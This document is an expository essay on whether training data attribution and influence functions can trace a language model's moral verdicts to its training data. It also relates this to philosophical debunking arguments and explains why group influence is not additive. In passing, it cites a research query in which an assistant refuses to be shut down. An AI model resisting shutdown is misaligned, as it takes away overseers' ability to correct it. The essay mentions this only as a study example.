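# Diffuse influence and group-level attribution of a language model's moral dispositions

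## Training data, moral verdicts and arguments from origins

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what comes next. It learns to do this from an enormous body of text, from which it also learns to call some acts wrong and others permissible. Sometimes a particular document accounts for what the model writes, as when it recites a famous poem. In other cases, called diffuse influence, the behaviour depends on so many documents that each one's share is negligible.

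Machine-learning researchers have methods for estimating how a model's behaviour depends on its training data, and an older dispute in philosophy concerns whether the origin of a moral belief can count for or against it. The methods and the dispute both bear on a model's moral verdicts, meaning its judgments that a particular act is right, wrong or permissible. The experimental evidence about these verdicts is mostly indirect. Experiments in this field tend to measure grammar, factual recall, political stances or broadly harmful behaviour, so conclusions about moral verdicts have to be inferred from those results.

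In an example with invented numbers, a user asks a model whether it was wrong to read a partner's private messages, and the model condemns the act with probability 0.90. If the same model had been trained without a body of text that includes advice forums, fiction, religious writing and philosophy, that probability would be 0.10. The difference of 0.80 is the effect of the whole body of text, and it doesn't show whether any single post, novel or sermon had an effect.

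### What a model trains on

The first stage of training, pretraining, uses by far the most text. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word). An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more likely. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models whose developers published the data for every stage. Pretraining used as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly from crawled sources, with a large collection of academic papers. The next stage used a further 100 billion tokens, emphasising code, mathematics and general knowledge, and was followed by training on long documents. Such text can contain moral judgments even when it is not about ethics, and a complaint about a flatmate, for example, contains several.

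Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on pairs of an instruction and a good answer, learning to make the answer likely given the instruction. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, used 2.1 million such pairs. Much of the data is mundane. About 302,000 examples come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and others include exercises in following precise instructions and a great deal of mathematics.

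Each example in preference training consists of a prompt, a response that annotators preferred, and one that they rejected. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes the main variants. Proximal policy optimisation first trains a separate reward model to imitate the annotators' choices. It then trains the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation does not use a reward model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

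Many developers add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. They supply prompts and a scoring rule, and the model learns from text it generates itself. This complicates any search for sources, since no outside author wrote the passages that earned the reward. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) lists 939,000 fine-tuning examples, 378,000 preference examples and 29,900 reinforcement examples for OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3. These datasets are tiny beside the trillions of tokens used in pretraining, but a small dataset late in training can still have a large effect.

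### Outputs, verdicts and dispositions

A model usually samples its answers, so the same question can receive different replies, and a single output is weak evidence of whether the model tends to condemn an act. Researchers can score that output as 0 or 1, depending on whether it condemns the act, or compute the probability that the model assigns to that exact response.

A verdict is worth attributing to anything only if it persists when the case is repeated and reworded. The natural measure is the share of responses that condemn the act, over many samples and several paraphrases of the same case, like the 0.90 in the invented example. Some studies use the most common answer instead. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) does so with three runs on each of 2,939 everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved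 badly. The four models tested, including GPT-4.1, gave inconsistent verdicts on 4–13% of cases when the prompt was unchanged. Trivial edits, such as changing the location or removing a sentence, flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is largely within that noise. Retelling the same conflict from another point of view flipped 24.3%.

Other models differ in how stable their moral verdicts are. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave matching yes-or-no verdicts on at least nine of ten paraphrase pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is around 20 percentage points either way. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports much less stability in Mistral Small 3.2, a 24-billion-parameter model. The rate at which it committed the violation under test varied by 71.3 percentage points across versions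 of a scenario that differed only in morally irrelevant ways, with 300 samples of each version. A model like that may have no stable verdict whose origin could be traced.

A disposition is broader. It is a tendency to respond in a certain way across many prompts, such as a tendency to side with privacy when the questions concern diaries, letters, phones and location tracking. Bhatia and colleagues give a definition that turns this into a number. For a topic $T$ and a model with parameters $\theta$,

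$$v_\theta(T) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\,p(s \mid x, y, T)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt on the topic, $y$ is a response that the model generates, and $p(s \mid x, y, T)$ is the probability that the response takes stance $s$: support, neutral or oppose. The average over prompts and responses is the model's "value" on that topic. In practice they put 550 questions to each model, 50 on each of 11 topics, collected five responses to each question, and had GPT-4o estimate the stance.

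Their topics include immigration, abortion and climate change, so the measure captures positions on public questions more than judgments of particular acts. An average over hundreds of prompts can also change without the verdict on one case changing, and vice versa. Findings about dispositions are therefore evidence about moral verdicts only to the extent that the two change together, which a researcher would have to check.

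### What the model would have done without the data

Training data attribution estimates how a model's behaviour depends on particular parts of its training data. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, divide the task into a behaviour to explain, the pieces of data that may have influenced it, and a measure of that influence. The pieces can be as small as a token or as large as a whole dataset. Most of the measures are based on how the model would behave if it had been trained without those pieces.

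The direct way to measure the data's influence is to remove the data, train again and compare the results. When a whole set of examples is removed, the difference is called the leave-group-out effect. In the invented case, it is a fall from 0.90 to 0.10. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training their 32-billion-parameter model took about 56 days on 1,024 graphics processors, or about $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Repeating that for each document in a corpus of trillions of tokens is not feasible.

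Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, replace the retraining with a formula. Suppose training has found the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, where the loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures how badly the model predicts example $z$. Now give $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$ in that average. If the loss surface is smooth and bowl-shaped, calculus shows how fast the minimum shifts as $\epsilon$ changes:

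$$\frac{d\hat\theta_{\epsilon,z}}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

Deleting $z$ amounts to setting $\epsilon = -1/n$. Following the shift through to some behaviour $f$, here the probability of condemning the partner's snooping, gives the approximation

$$f(\hat\theta_{-z}) - f(\hat\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

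The left-hand side is the change in behaviour when $z$ is absent. On the right, the last factor is the training-example gradient, the direction in which moving the parameters most quickly makes the model worse at predicting $z$. Training on $z$ pushes the parameters the opposite way, so without $z$ they move back along this direction. The middle factor, $H^{-1}$, determines how far they move. It is the inverse of the Hessian $H$, which measures how sharply the loss over all the training data curves in each direction around $\hat\theta$. Because of the inverse, removing $z$ hardly moves the parameters where the loss curves steeply and the rest of the data holds them in place, but moves them a long way where the loss is nearly flat. The first factor, the behaviour gradient, measures how much the probability of condemnation changes as the parameters move.

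In a made-up model with a single parameter, suppose the probability of condemnation rises by 0.5 for each unit of the parameter, the curvature is 2, the example's gradient is −4, and there are 1,000 examples. The predicted change from deleting the example is (1/1,000) × 0.5 × (1/2) × (−4) = −0.001, which lowers the probability from 0.900 to 0.899. With a curvature of 20, the change would be a tenth as large. A negative result means the example had been supporting the behaviour.

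Sign conventions vary in this literature, which causes some confusion. Many studies use the loss on a test sentence as the behaviour, so a helpful example gets a positive number because removing it raises the loss. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence* that the original deep-learning formulation reported the effect of adding weight to an example, which reverses the sign. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) likewise describes the effect of adding one more copy of an example to the dataset.

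The derivation assumes that the loss surface has a single, well-defined minimum and that the model has reached it. Large neural networks satisfy neither condition. Their loss surfaces have flat and downward-curving directions, where $H^{-1}$ is unstable or undefined, and developers rarely train them to convergence. The usual fix adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction. This makes the calculation possible, but it then estimates something other than the effect of actually deleting an example. Even exact retraining gives a noisy measure of that effect, because two runs on identical data can differ by chance. A formula that treats examples one at a time can also miss the combined effect of a group.

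Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence scores on small models of the GPT-2 type. They split a corpus into sentences with and without some property, either a grammatical construction or a fact about the world. They trained one model on everything and another without the relevant sentences, confirmed that the first model had learned the property from those sentences, and then checked whether influence scores picked them out. On average the high-scoring examples were relevant, though they did not always contain the property. Moral verdicts would be a harder test, because the design requires a property that a filter can isolate in particular examples. Disapproval of reading someone's messages, for example, may come from many passages about trust, jealousy and secrets, few of which mention a phone.

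### Debunking and vindicating by origins

A successful attribution would give a causal account of the model's moral dispositions, and philosophers disagree about how far a belief's causal history can support or undermine it. The standard warning is against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of treating a belief's origin as settling whether it is justified. But some origins do matter. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, uses the example of someone who forms a belief by flipping a coin. Once she learns this, she should not keep the belief on that basis.

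A debunking genealogy is an account of a belief's origin that removes or weakens the reason to trust it. Kahane describes debunking arguments as having two premises. The causal premise is that some process explains why a person holds the belief, and the epistemic premise is that this process does not track the truth. Together they imply that the person's belief is unjustified. One of his examples comes from Peter Singer, who suggests that people may think as they do about abortion, suicide and voluntary euthanasia because they grew up in a society that Christianity dominated for two thousand years. If that is the whole explanation, and if the religious premises were mistaken, the common intuition about euthanasia no longer counts as evidence. Euthanasia might still be wrong, because the argument undermines the grounds for a belief without showing that the belief is false.

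Kahane's causal premise is hard to satisfy. Any full history of a belief will include irrelevant causes, so finding one proves little. The process that fails to track the truth must explain the belief so completely that good reasons could not have contributed. He also argues that the strategy presupposes objective moral truths for a process to track or miss, and many philosophers deny that such truths exist.

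A vindicating genealogy, by contrast, explains a belief's origin in a way that gives a reason to trust or keep it. Queloz (2018), in *How genealogies can affect the space of reasons*, discusses Bernard Williams's account of truthfulness. Williams imagines a simple community whose members need information from one another, and so have a use for accuracy, the care to get things right, and sincerity, the readiness to pass information on honestly. Since every human society has the same need, learning where truthfulness comes from gives people a reason to go on valuing it. In *Genealogy, Evaluation, and Engineering* (2021), Queloz contrasts origins in an important practical need, such as this one, with origins in a sinister motive.

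Queloz writes mainly about practices and concepts, which are neither true nor false. For a belief, the parallel argument would be that a highly reliable process produced it, and a moral verdict is closer to a belief than to a practice. For practices, Queloz also allows a third result, in which the origin gives no reason for or against the practice. People can then continue the practice without a vindication, which he does not find alarming.

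### A history that someone wrote down

Genealogies of human moral beliefs have few records to draw on. Kahane calls the historical explanations of Nietzsche and Singer "at best sketchy speculations", and Queloz treats Williams's story as a model of human needs rather than as documentary history. Nor can anyone rerun European history without Christianity to see what people would then think of euthanasia.

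The causal premise of a debunking argument seems easier to test for a language model. For a fully open model such as Olmo 3, anyone can inspect the training text, the code and the intermediate versions of the model, and someone with enough money can repeat the training with part of it left out. This holds for only a few models. Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* that commercial services do not disclose what they trained on.

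Even a complete record of the training data may not reveal the source of a model's moral verdict. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, compared more than 26,000 of a model's responses to moral problems with training text and found verbatim overlap of only about 3%. This suggests that copying is not the main source of the responses. It does not show that influence is diffuse, because matching words does not establish causes and a document can shape an answer without sharing its wording. If influence scores also single out no document, there is no author whose motives a critic could question and no argument that a defender could present as sound.

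That would weaken the argument less than it seems to. Singer's explanation relied on two thousand years of Christianity, a vast and varied group of influences, rather than on any single document. In the invented case, someone who suspects that the model condemns snooping only because of religious teaching can predict that the 0.90 would fall a long way if the model were trained without the religious writing but with the forums, the fiction and the philosophy.

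## How thinly influence is spread over documents

To find out how a total effect, such as the 0.80 in the snooping example, divides among documents, researchers need a measure of concentration.

### Measuring concentration

Suppose an attribution method gives every document a score, and the scores add up to the whole effect. Real influences often fail to add up, because documents interact, but the assumption makes the measures easy to define. A document's share $w_i$ is its score divided by the total. One measure of concentration is simply the share that the top $k$ documents hold. Another is the effective number of documents:

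$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

It equals 100 when 100 documents have equal shares, and 1 when a single document has all the influence.

In a hypothetical corpus of 10 million documents, the top 10,000 hold 30% of the influence in equal parts, and the rest share the other 70% equally. Each top document then holds 0.003%, so the top 100 together hold only 0.3%. The squared shares add up to about 0.000009, and the inverse of that sum gives an effective number of about 110,000 documents. Influence is concentrated in that a thousandth of the documents hold nearly a third of it, but it is also diffuse because no document holds more than 0.003%. The effective number barely reflects the long tail, because squaring shrinks small shares so much that the other 9.99 million documents contribute less than 1% of the sum, despite holding most of the influence.

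Influence can also be positive or negative. Some documents push the model towards condemning the partner who snoops and others push it away, and a corpus with both strict advice columns and jealous forum threads will contain plenty of each. Suppose 1,000 documents score +0.01 and 920 score −0.01. The net effect is 0.80, so each document's share is plus or minus 1.25%, and the formula gives an effective number of 3.3, even though 1,920 documents have influences of equal size. Taking absolute values gives 1,920, and keeping only the positive scores gives 1,000. Both numbers are sensible, but neither shows how much of the influence cancelled out.

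### Early measurements in large models

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They used four pretrained models, with about 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, and made the calculation feasible by approximating the curvature matrix in a form that takes little compute to invert. Each query was a prompt with a fixed completion. The score of a 512-token training passage estimated how much the log-probability of that completion would rise if the training data contained one more copy of the passage.

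The queries ranged from completing "Inflation is often measured using" to a dialogue in which an assistant refuses to be shut down. None was a question about whether an act was wrong. The closest was a dialogue in which a user offers to let the assistant give a slightly harmful answer now if it gives an especially harmless one next time. The assistant calls this a terrible idea, which resembles a moral verdict, but the scores concern the probability of that one reply, not how often the model rejects such deals.

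Grosse and colleagues scored more than five million passages and examined the 500 highest scores for each query. For most queries, a power law fitted these scores best. Under a power law, each doubling of the score makes passages rarer by the same factor, which leaves a few scores far above the rest. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages held between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. The researchers suspect that these figures understate the concentration. If many passages have small, random influences that cancel out, counting only the positive ones inflates the total and makes the top passages' share look smaller.

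For three queries, including the shutdown dialogue, the fitted power law has an infinite standard deviation. Because the effective number depends on squared shares, a few passages with extreme scores could determine it almost entirely. This scan covered only a fraction of the pretraining data and could easily have missed such passages.

They still call the influence diffuse because the scores are small in absolute terms. A score of 1 would multiply the probability of the completion by about 2.7. For the eight queries that they plotted for the largest model, no passage scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. Training has to raise the log-probability of a whole completion by much more than that. If it had raised the log-probability by 70, for example, it would take 700 passages with a score of 0.1 to account for the rise. A handful of sources therefore can't explain the completion,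 but hundreds or thousands that each matter a little could. Anthropic's summary of the work accordingly describes the model as doing something between splicing together a few examples and drawing evenly on millions.

Single passages may also matter less in larger models. In four of the printed examples, the passage shown for the largest model scored lower than the one shown for the smallest:

| Query | 810 million parameters | 52 billion parameters |
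|---|---:|---:|
| Proposed deal between helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.681 | 0.126 |
| How economists measure inflation | 0.122 | 0.055 |
| Deliberately false answer about Canada's prime minister | 2.570 | 0.096 |
| Word problem about selling clips | 0.411 | 0.081 |

The passage that scored 2.570 mentions Nickelback, a band that also appears in the completion. In the smaller model, the influential passages tended to share words with the query, while in the larger one they tended to share its theme, though four examples are too few to establish a trend. The study covered only pretraining, so it concerns how the model became able to produce a reply, not why a fine-tuned assistant gives that reply rather than another.

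### Facts, procedures and a moral topic

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and scored every passage for its influence on about 5,400 factual completions. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten highest-scoring passages stated the fact. When passages were ranked by BM25, a standard search formula that matches words, the figure was 84.5%.

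Passages that stated a fact often affected the model less than other passages did. The researchers gave the finished model one more training step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. Passages chosen by their influence method raised that probability by 2.11% on average, while those chosen by BM25 raised it by 0.83%. In a smaller test with Wikipedia sentences, the influence method's choices raised it by 0.90%, while sentences that stated the fact raised it by 0.52%.

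Many influential passages seem to reinforce a prior, a general expectation about which answers are likely. When the completion was that the Munich Symphony Orchestra comes from Germany, the most influential passage was a recording credit for an Amsterdam orchestra. For a question about Alemayehu Shumye, who died in Addis Ababa, it was the biography of a professor in California with the same first name. A verdict on snooping could similarly be supported by stories in which secrecy between partners ends badly and nobody discusses privacy. The extension to moral verdicts is only an analogy, since Chang and colleagues studied questions with known answers.

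Chang and colleagues' scores can't show how thinly influence is spread. Their method rescales every passage's gradient to the same length, which improves the ranking but means the scores no longer add up to a total effect. It also uses the model from the end of training. Fewer of the top passages were relevant for the most common facts, and Chang and colleagues suggest this is partly due to saturation, meaning that the model learned these facts early and the passages that taught them had small gradients by the end. The same could happen with widely shared moral judgments. If a model learns early that theft is wrong, passages that condemn theft may all score close to zero at the end, however much they mattered earlier in training.

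In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) scored documents from 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining data for their influence on models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Each factual answer relied on a mostly distinct set of documents. But for simple mathematical problems, a document often had a similar influence on different questions of the same type, and the highest-ranked documents often showed a solution method in formulas or code.

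If moral verdicts resemble the mathematical problems, the same advice columns might lead a model to condemn a partner who reads messages, a parent who reads a diary and an employer who tracks a phone. The disposition to side with privacy would then have an identifiable set of sources. If moral verdicts resemble facts, each verdict would have its own sources. Ruis and colleagues didn't test moral questions, but a researcher could score the same documents against several privacy cases and check whether the scores correlate.

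*Small edits, large models* (2026) is closer to a moral subject. It studies how Wikipedia edits by animal advocates affect a model's values, using a training set of only 236 documents. On 80 queries about animal welfare, advocacy edits filled the top ten places in the influence rankings in each of five training runs. On general queries about the same entities, they filled about half, as chance would predict. Rankings on a moral topic can therefore be stable across runs. However, the scores measure influence on the model's predictions, not whether it judges a practice wrong. The result also can't settle whether influence in pretraining is diffuse, because even an equal split among 236 documents would give each about 0.4% of the influence, which is far from negligible.

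### The smallest effect that retraining can detect

The obvious check on an influence score is to retrain the model without the document. But chance differences between runs get in the way, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, treat each training run as one draw from a probability distribution over models. They define the influence of a document $z$ as the difference between two distributions of some measured behaviour $m$:

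$$\text{DistInf}(z) = \Delta\big(P_{\mathcal{D}}(m),\; P_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z}(m)\big)$$

Here $P_{\mathcal{D}}(m)$ is the distribution over runs on the full dataset $\mathcal{D}$, $P_{\mathcal{D}\setminus z}(m)$ is the distribution without $z$, and $\Delta$ measures how far apart they are. If $\Delta$ is the difference in means, this is the average effect of the document. Other measures detect effects that an average would hide. In a small regression task, removing one data point changed the average prediction only modestly but made predictions vary much more between runs. Likewise, removing some documents might leave the average probability of condemning the snooping partner at 0.90, with half the runs at 0.82 and half at 0.98.

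The framework also makes influence functions more credible. The usual derivation requires a bowl-shaped loss surface, but Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that influence functions can approximate the change in the distribution without one, under other assumptions. Their demonstrations used small networks and standard test datasets, not language models.

Randomness limits how small an effect retraining can reveal. Return to the corpus of 10 million documents, and suppose its total effect on the verdict is 0.80, with a standard deviation of 0.02 between runs. Assume, for this step only, that influences add up. A top document then has an effect $\delta$ of 0.80 × 0.00003 = 0.000024. A researcher who trains $n$ models with the document and $n$ without it can estimate the difference with a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. If the effect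 has to be at least two standard errors, then

$$n \;\geq\; \frac{8\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \;=\; \frac{8 \times 0.02^2}{0.000024^2} \;\approx\; 5.6 \text{ million}$$

runs in each arm. A document from the long tail would need about a trillion. The top 10,000 documents together have an effect of 0.24, more than eight standard errors with a single run in each arm, so one run is enough. With single runs, the smallest detectable set would contain about 2,400 of the top documents.

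These figures are lenient, because when the true effect is exactly two standard errors, about half of all such experiments would miss the criterion. The standard deviation must also be estimated from other runs, since it can't be estimated from one run per arm.

The value of 0.02 is invented, and most measured values are for other quantities. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) gives a standard deviation of about 0.008 in the loss, from five runs of a 300-million-parameter model. Changing only the starting parameters or only the data order produced nearly as much variation as changing both. *Signal and Noise* (2025) describes such estimates as too expensive for large models. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein trained 45 additional models with up to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across random seeds, but some runs were outliers,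 and an outlier could spoil a comparison with only one run in each arm.

Asking the model more questions does not remove this noise. As *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, all queries to a model share its training run, so their errors are correlated. If a run happens to produce a model that is slightly severe about privacy in general, averaging over 500 prompts about diaries and phones won't correct for it. Researchers have to average over several runs instead, and some use five. In the invented example, five runs in each arm would reduce the smallest detectable effect from about 0.057 to 0.025.

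A critic may want to know about one particular model rather than an average over retrained models. *MAGIC* (2025) notes that standard attribution predicts how a newly trained model would behave on average, not how an existing model would have turned out on different data. It proposes fixing the randomness in training so that only changes to the data can alter the output. Even a tiny effect then has a definite value. But if the effect disappeared under another random seed, it would be a poor explanation of why models trained on this corpus condemn snooping. *Small edits, large models* used this method and repeated it with five data orders to guard against this problem.

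### Whether "diffuse" describes the model or the method

Diffuse influence would produce a long list of low scores, but so would an inaccurate method. Suppose that all the influence on a verdict came from 100 documents, each with a true score of 1, and that the method added a random error, typically of size 0.01, to each of 10 million scores. The positive errors would add up to about 40,000, so the 100 true sources would appear to hold about 0.25% of the positive influence.

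*A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) found that noise from starting parameters and batch composition often dominates attribution values, and that single examples have less effect as datasets grow. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried. They attribute this partly to approximation errors and to fine-tuning that may not have converged. Their most basic objection is that a change in a model's parameters need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

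Controlled experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues show how a method can miss sources that exist. Sentences with the property under test made up as much as 86% of the ten ranked most influential for one grammatical construction, but at most 30% for reflexives such as "herself" and 35% for facts. For reflexives, the influence scores were at fault, because BM25 found the relevant sentences every time from their wording.

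Attribution methods also disagree about which documents matter. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on loss gradients, the model's internal states, external text-embedding models and word overlap. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and scored 1,000 documents per combination. In one test, they used one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only between methods in the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only between word overlap and text embeddings.

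Agreement over the full rankings was weaker still. The rankings from simple gradient similarity and influence functions had a negligible correlation, even though both methods start from the same gradients and each could predict the other's pairwise choices well. Top-$k$ shares and effective numbers depend on the whole set of scores, so two methods that usually agree on which of two documents matters more could still produce very different estimates of how thinly the influence is spread.

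The comparison had no correct answer to check against, so it can't show which method is right. Its datasets covered general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and fact tracing. In the one observation that bears on moral behaviour, several methods grouped examples in which a model refuses an unsafe request with examples in which it states its knowledge cutoff date. Schoenegger and Roth found no common topic in these groups. A high score for a refusal may therefore reflect a standard way of responding, with little connection to any moral reason for refusing.

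Some flaws in attribution methods make influence look more concentrated than it is. Chang and colleagues found that long or repetitive passages could rank near the top even when they had little relevance to the query. Results for large categories of text seem more stable than those for single documents. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the pattern of contributions from different domains was highly consistent across runs of small models that shared a data order.

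Retraining could settle part of the question. In the invented corpus, removing the top 10,000 documents should lower the probability of condemnation by 0.24, while removing 10,000 at random should lower it by about 0.0008. A fall close to 0.24 would show that a thousandth of the corpus has a large effect and that those documents could be identified from the scores. No detectable fall would be harder to interpret. The influence might be spread more evenly than the scores implied, the method might have picked the wrong documents, or other documents in the corpus might have the same effect as the ones removed.

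## Why a group's influence is not the sum of its members'

A single document's score estimates what happens when only that document is removed, so it can't show whether the remaining documents would produce the same effect without it. Measuring the combined effect of a set of documents requires removing the whole set.

For a group of documents $G$ and a behaviour $f$, the leave-group-out effect is

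$$\mathcal{I}(G) = f(\hat\theta_{-G}) - f(\hat\theta)$$

where $\hat\theta_{-G}$ stands for the parameters after training without $G$. With the probability of condemnation as $f$, removing the whole body of text in the snooping example has an effect of −0.80. Because training involves chance, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, average $f$ over training runs on each side, and they subtract in the other order, so a helpful group gets a positive number.

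They also argue that a group is a better unit than a document, because the effect of one document is usually too small to detect and because testing groups takes less compute. Testing a corpus divided into $k$ groups requires training only $k+1$ models.

Even $k+1$ models are too many for most researchers to train, so they usually compute a score for each document and add up the scores.

### Two groups, four training runs

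Suppose the training text that influences the model's verdict on snooping falls into two groups. Group A contains the advice forums and the fiction, and group B contains the religious writing and the philosophy. A researcher trains the model four times: with neither group, with only A, with only B, and with both. The table gives the probability that each resulting model condemns the snooping in two invented cases.

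| Training data includes | Redundant groups | Complementary groups |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither A nor B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A only | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| B only | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Both A and B | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the redundant case, removing A from the full corpus lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.86, and removing B lowers it to 0.88. These removal effects sum to 0.06, but removing both groups lowers the probability by 0.80. Adding A to the corpus with neither group raises the probability by 0.78, and adding B instead raises it by 0.76. These addition effects sum to 1.54, but a probability can change by at most 1.

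The removal effects sum to less than the groups' combined influence, and the addition effects sum to more, because removal measures each group with the other present and addition measures it with the other absent. When the researcher removes A, B still produces the effect they share, so the removal effects leave out nearly all of it. When the researcher adds A to a corpus without B, the shared effect counts towards A, and it counts again towards B when the researcher adds B alone.

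Both errors reverse when the groups are complementary. Suppose the model learns from A that messages are private and from B that violating someone's privacy is wrong, and it must learn both to reach the verdict. Removing either group lowers the probability of the verdict by 0.80, so the removal effects sum to 1.60, twice the joint effect. Adding either group to a corpus without the other doesn't change the probability, so the addition effects sum to zero.

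One number measures the interaction in each case. Write $f_A$ for the probability with A only, $f_{AB}$ for the probability with both, and so on:

$$f_{AB} - f_A - f_B + f_\emptyset$$

In the redundant case, the interaction is 0.90 − 0.88 − 0.86 + 0.10 = −0.74, so the removal effects sum to 0.74 less than the joint effect and the addition effects sum to 0.74 more. In the complementary case, the interaction is +0.80, so the removal effects sum to 0.80 more than the joint effect and the addition effects sum to 0.80 less.

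In the redundant case, the probability falls only to 0.88 when the developer removes B. A critic who wants to debunk the verdict by claiming that the model condemns snooping only because of religious teaching would wrongly predict a large fall. But training on B without A still produces a probability of 0.86, so B is nearly enough for the verdict though not necessary for it, which the critic could not learn from the removal effect alone.

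### Why the standard estimate adds up

The usual estimate for a group is additive because of two straight-line approximations, and it would be additive for any model. The derivation starts as it does for a single example, with a little extra weight $\epsilon$ on every member of $G$. Let $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ be the parameters that minimise the resulting loss. At a minimum the gradient is zero:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\epsilon)) + \epsilon\sum_{i\in G}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\hat\theta(\epsilon)) = 0$$

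This holds for every small $\epsilon$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is also zero. Taking that derivative at $\epsilon = 0$ and solving for the slope of $\hat\theta(\epsilon)$ gives

$$\frac{d\hat\theta(\epsilon)}{d\epsilon}\bigg|_{\epsilon=0} = -\sum_{i\in G} u_i, \qquad u_i = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\hat\theta)$$

Removing the group means going from $\epsilon = 0$ to $\epsilon = -1/n$. The first approximation treats the path between these points as a straight line, so the parameters move by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G} u_i$. The second treats the behaviour as a straight-line function of the parameters, which gives

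$$\mathcal{I}(G) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in G}\nabla_\theta f(\hat\theta)^{\top} u_i$$

Each term in the sum is the influence of one example, calculated with the earlier formula. No term depends on which other examples are in the group, so the estimate cannot include interactions between examples, even if the trained model has large ones. Ley and colleagues compute the same sum faster by taking a single gradient for the whole group.

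Adding up the members' influences can be off by a factor of two, even in a very small model. Suppose the model's only parameter is the average of 100 numbers, one per document, where 1 means that the document condemns snooping and 0 means that it doesn't. Fifty documents condemn it, so the average is 0.50. The influence formula predicts that deleting one of those fifty lowers the average by 0.005, which is almost exactly right. Adding the predictions for all fifty gives a fall of 0.25, but deleting them all leaves only zeros, so the average falls by 0.50.

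The formula fails here because it holds the weight of each remaining document fixed. As the researcher deletes documents, each remaining one gains weight in the average, so later deletions change the average more than earlier ones. Adding documents reduces the weight of each one. The formula predicts that adding fifty more condemning documents raises the average by 0.25, but the new average is 100/150, a rise of only 0.17. The sum underestimates the effect of removing the documents and overestimates the effect of adding more, as it does for the redundant groups.

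### How accurate the sum is in practice

Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, tested how well the sum of members' influences predicts a group's influence. They used logistic regression, a simple classifier whose loss surface is bowl-shaped, on five datasets, including spam filtering, hospital readmission and handwritten digits. For each dataset they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. To make the test hard, they mostly chose groups whose members resembled one another or had a strong influence in the same direction. Then they removed each group, retrained the classifier and compared the actual change with the predicted one.

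The predicted effects were often badly wrong in size, but their order across groups was nearly right. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects, which equals 1 when two rankings match, was between 0.89 and 0.99. The sum also tended to underestimate the effect of removing a group, except when it predicted that the removal would improve the model's performance on the test example.

Koh and colleagues could explain this success only in part. They proved that the sum underestimates the effect of removing a group in some restricted settings, such as when the group consists of copies of one example. The error in those settings is largest when little of the remaining data resembles what was removed, as when the group contains nearly all the text about privacy. They also constructed counterexamples in which the sum and a more accurate approximation had opposite signs. Real datasets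 seem to have some property that prevents this, but nobody has shown that a web corpus has it.

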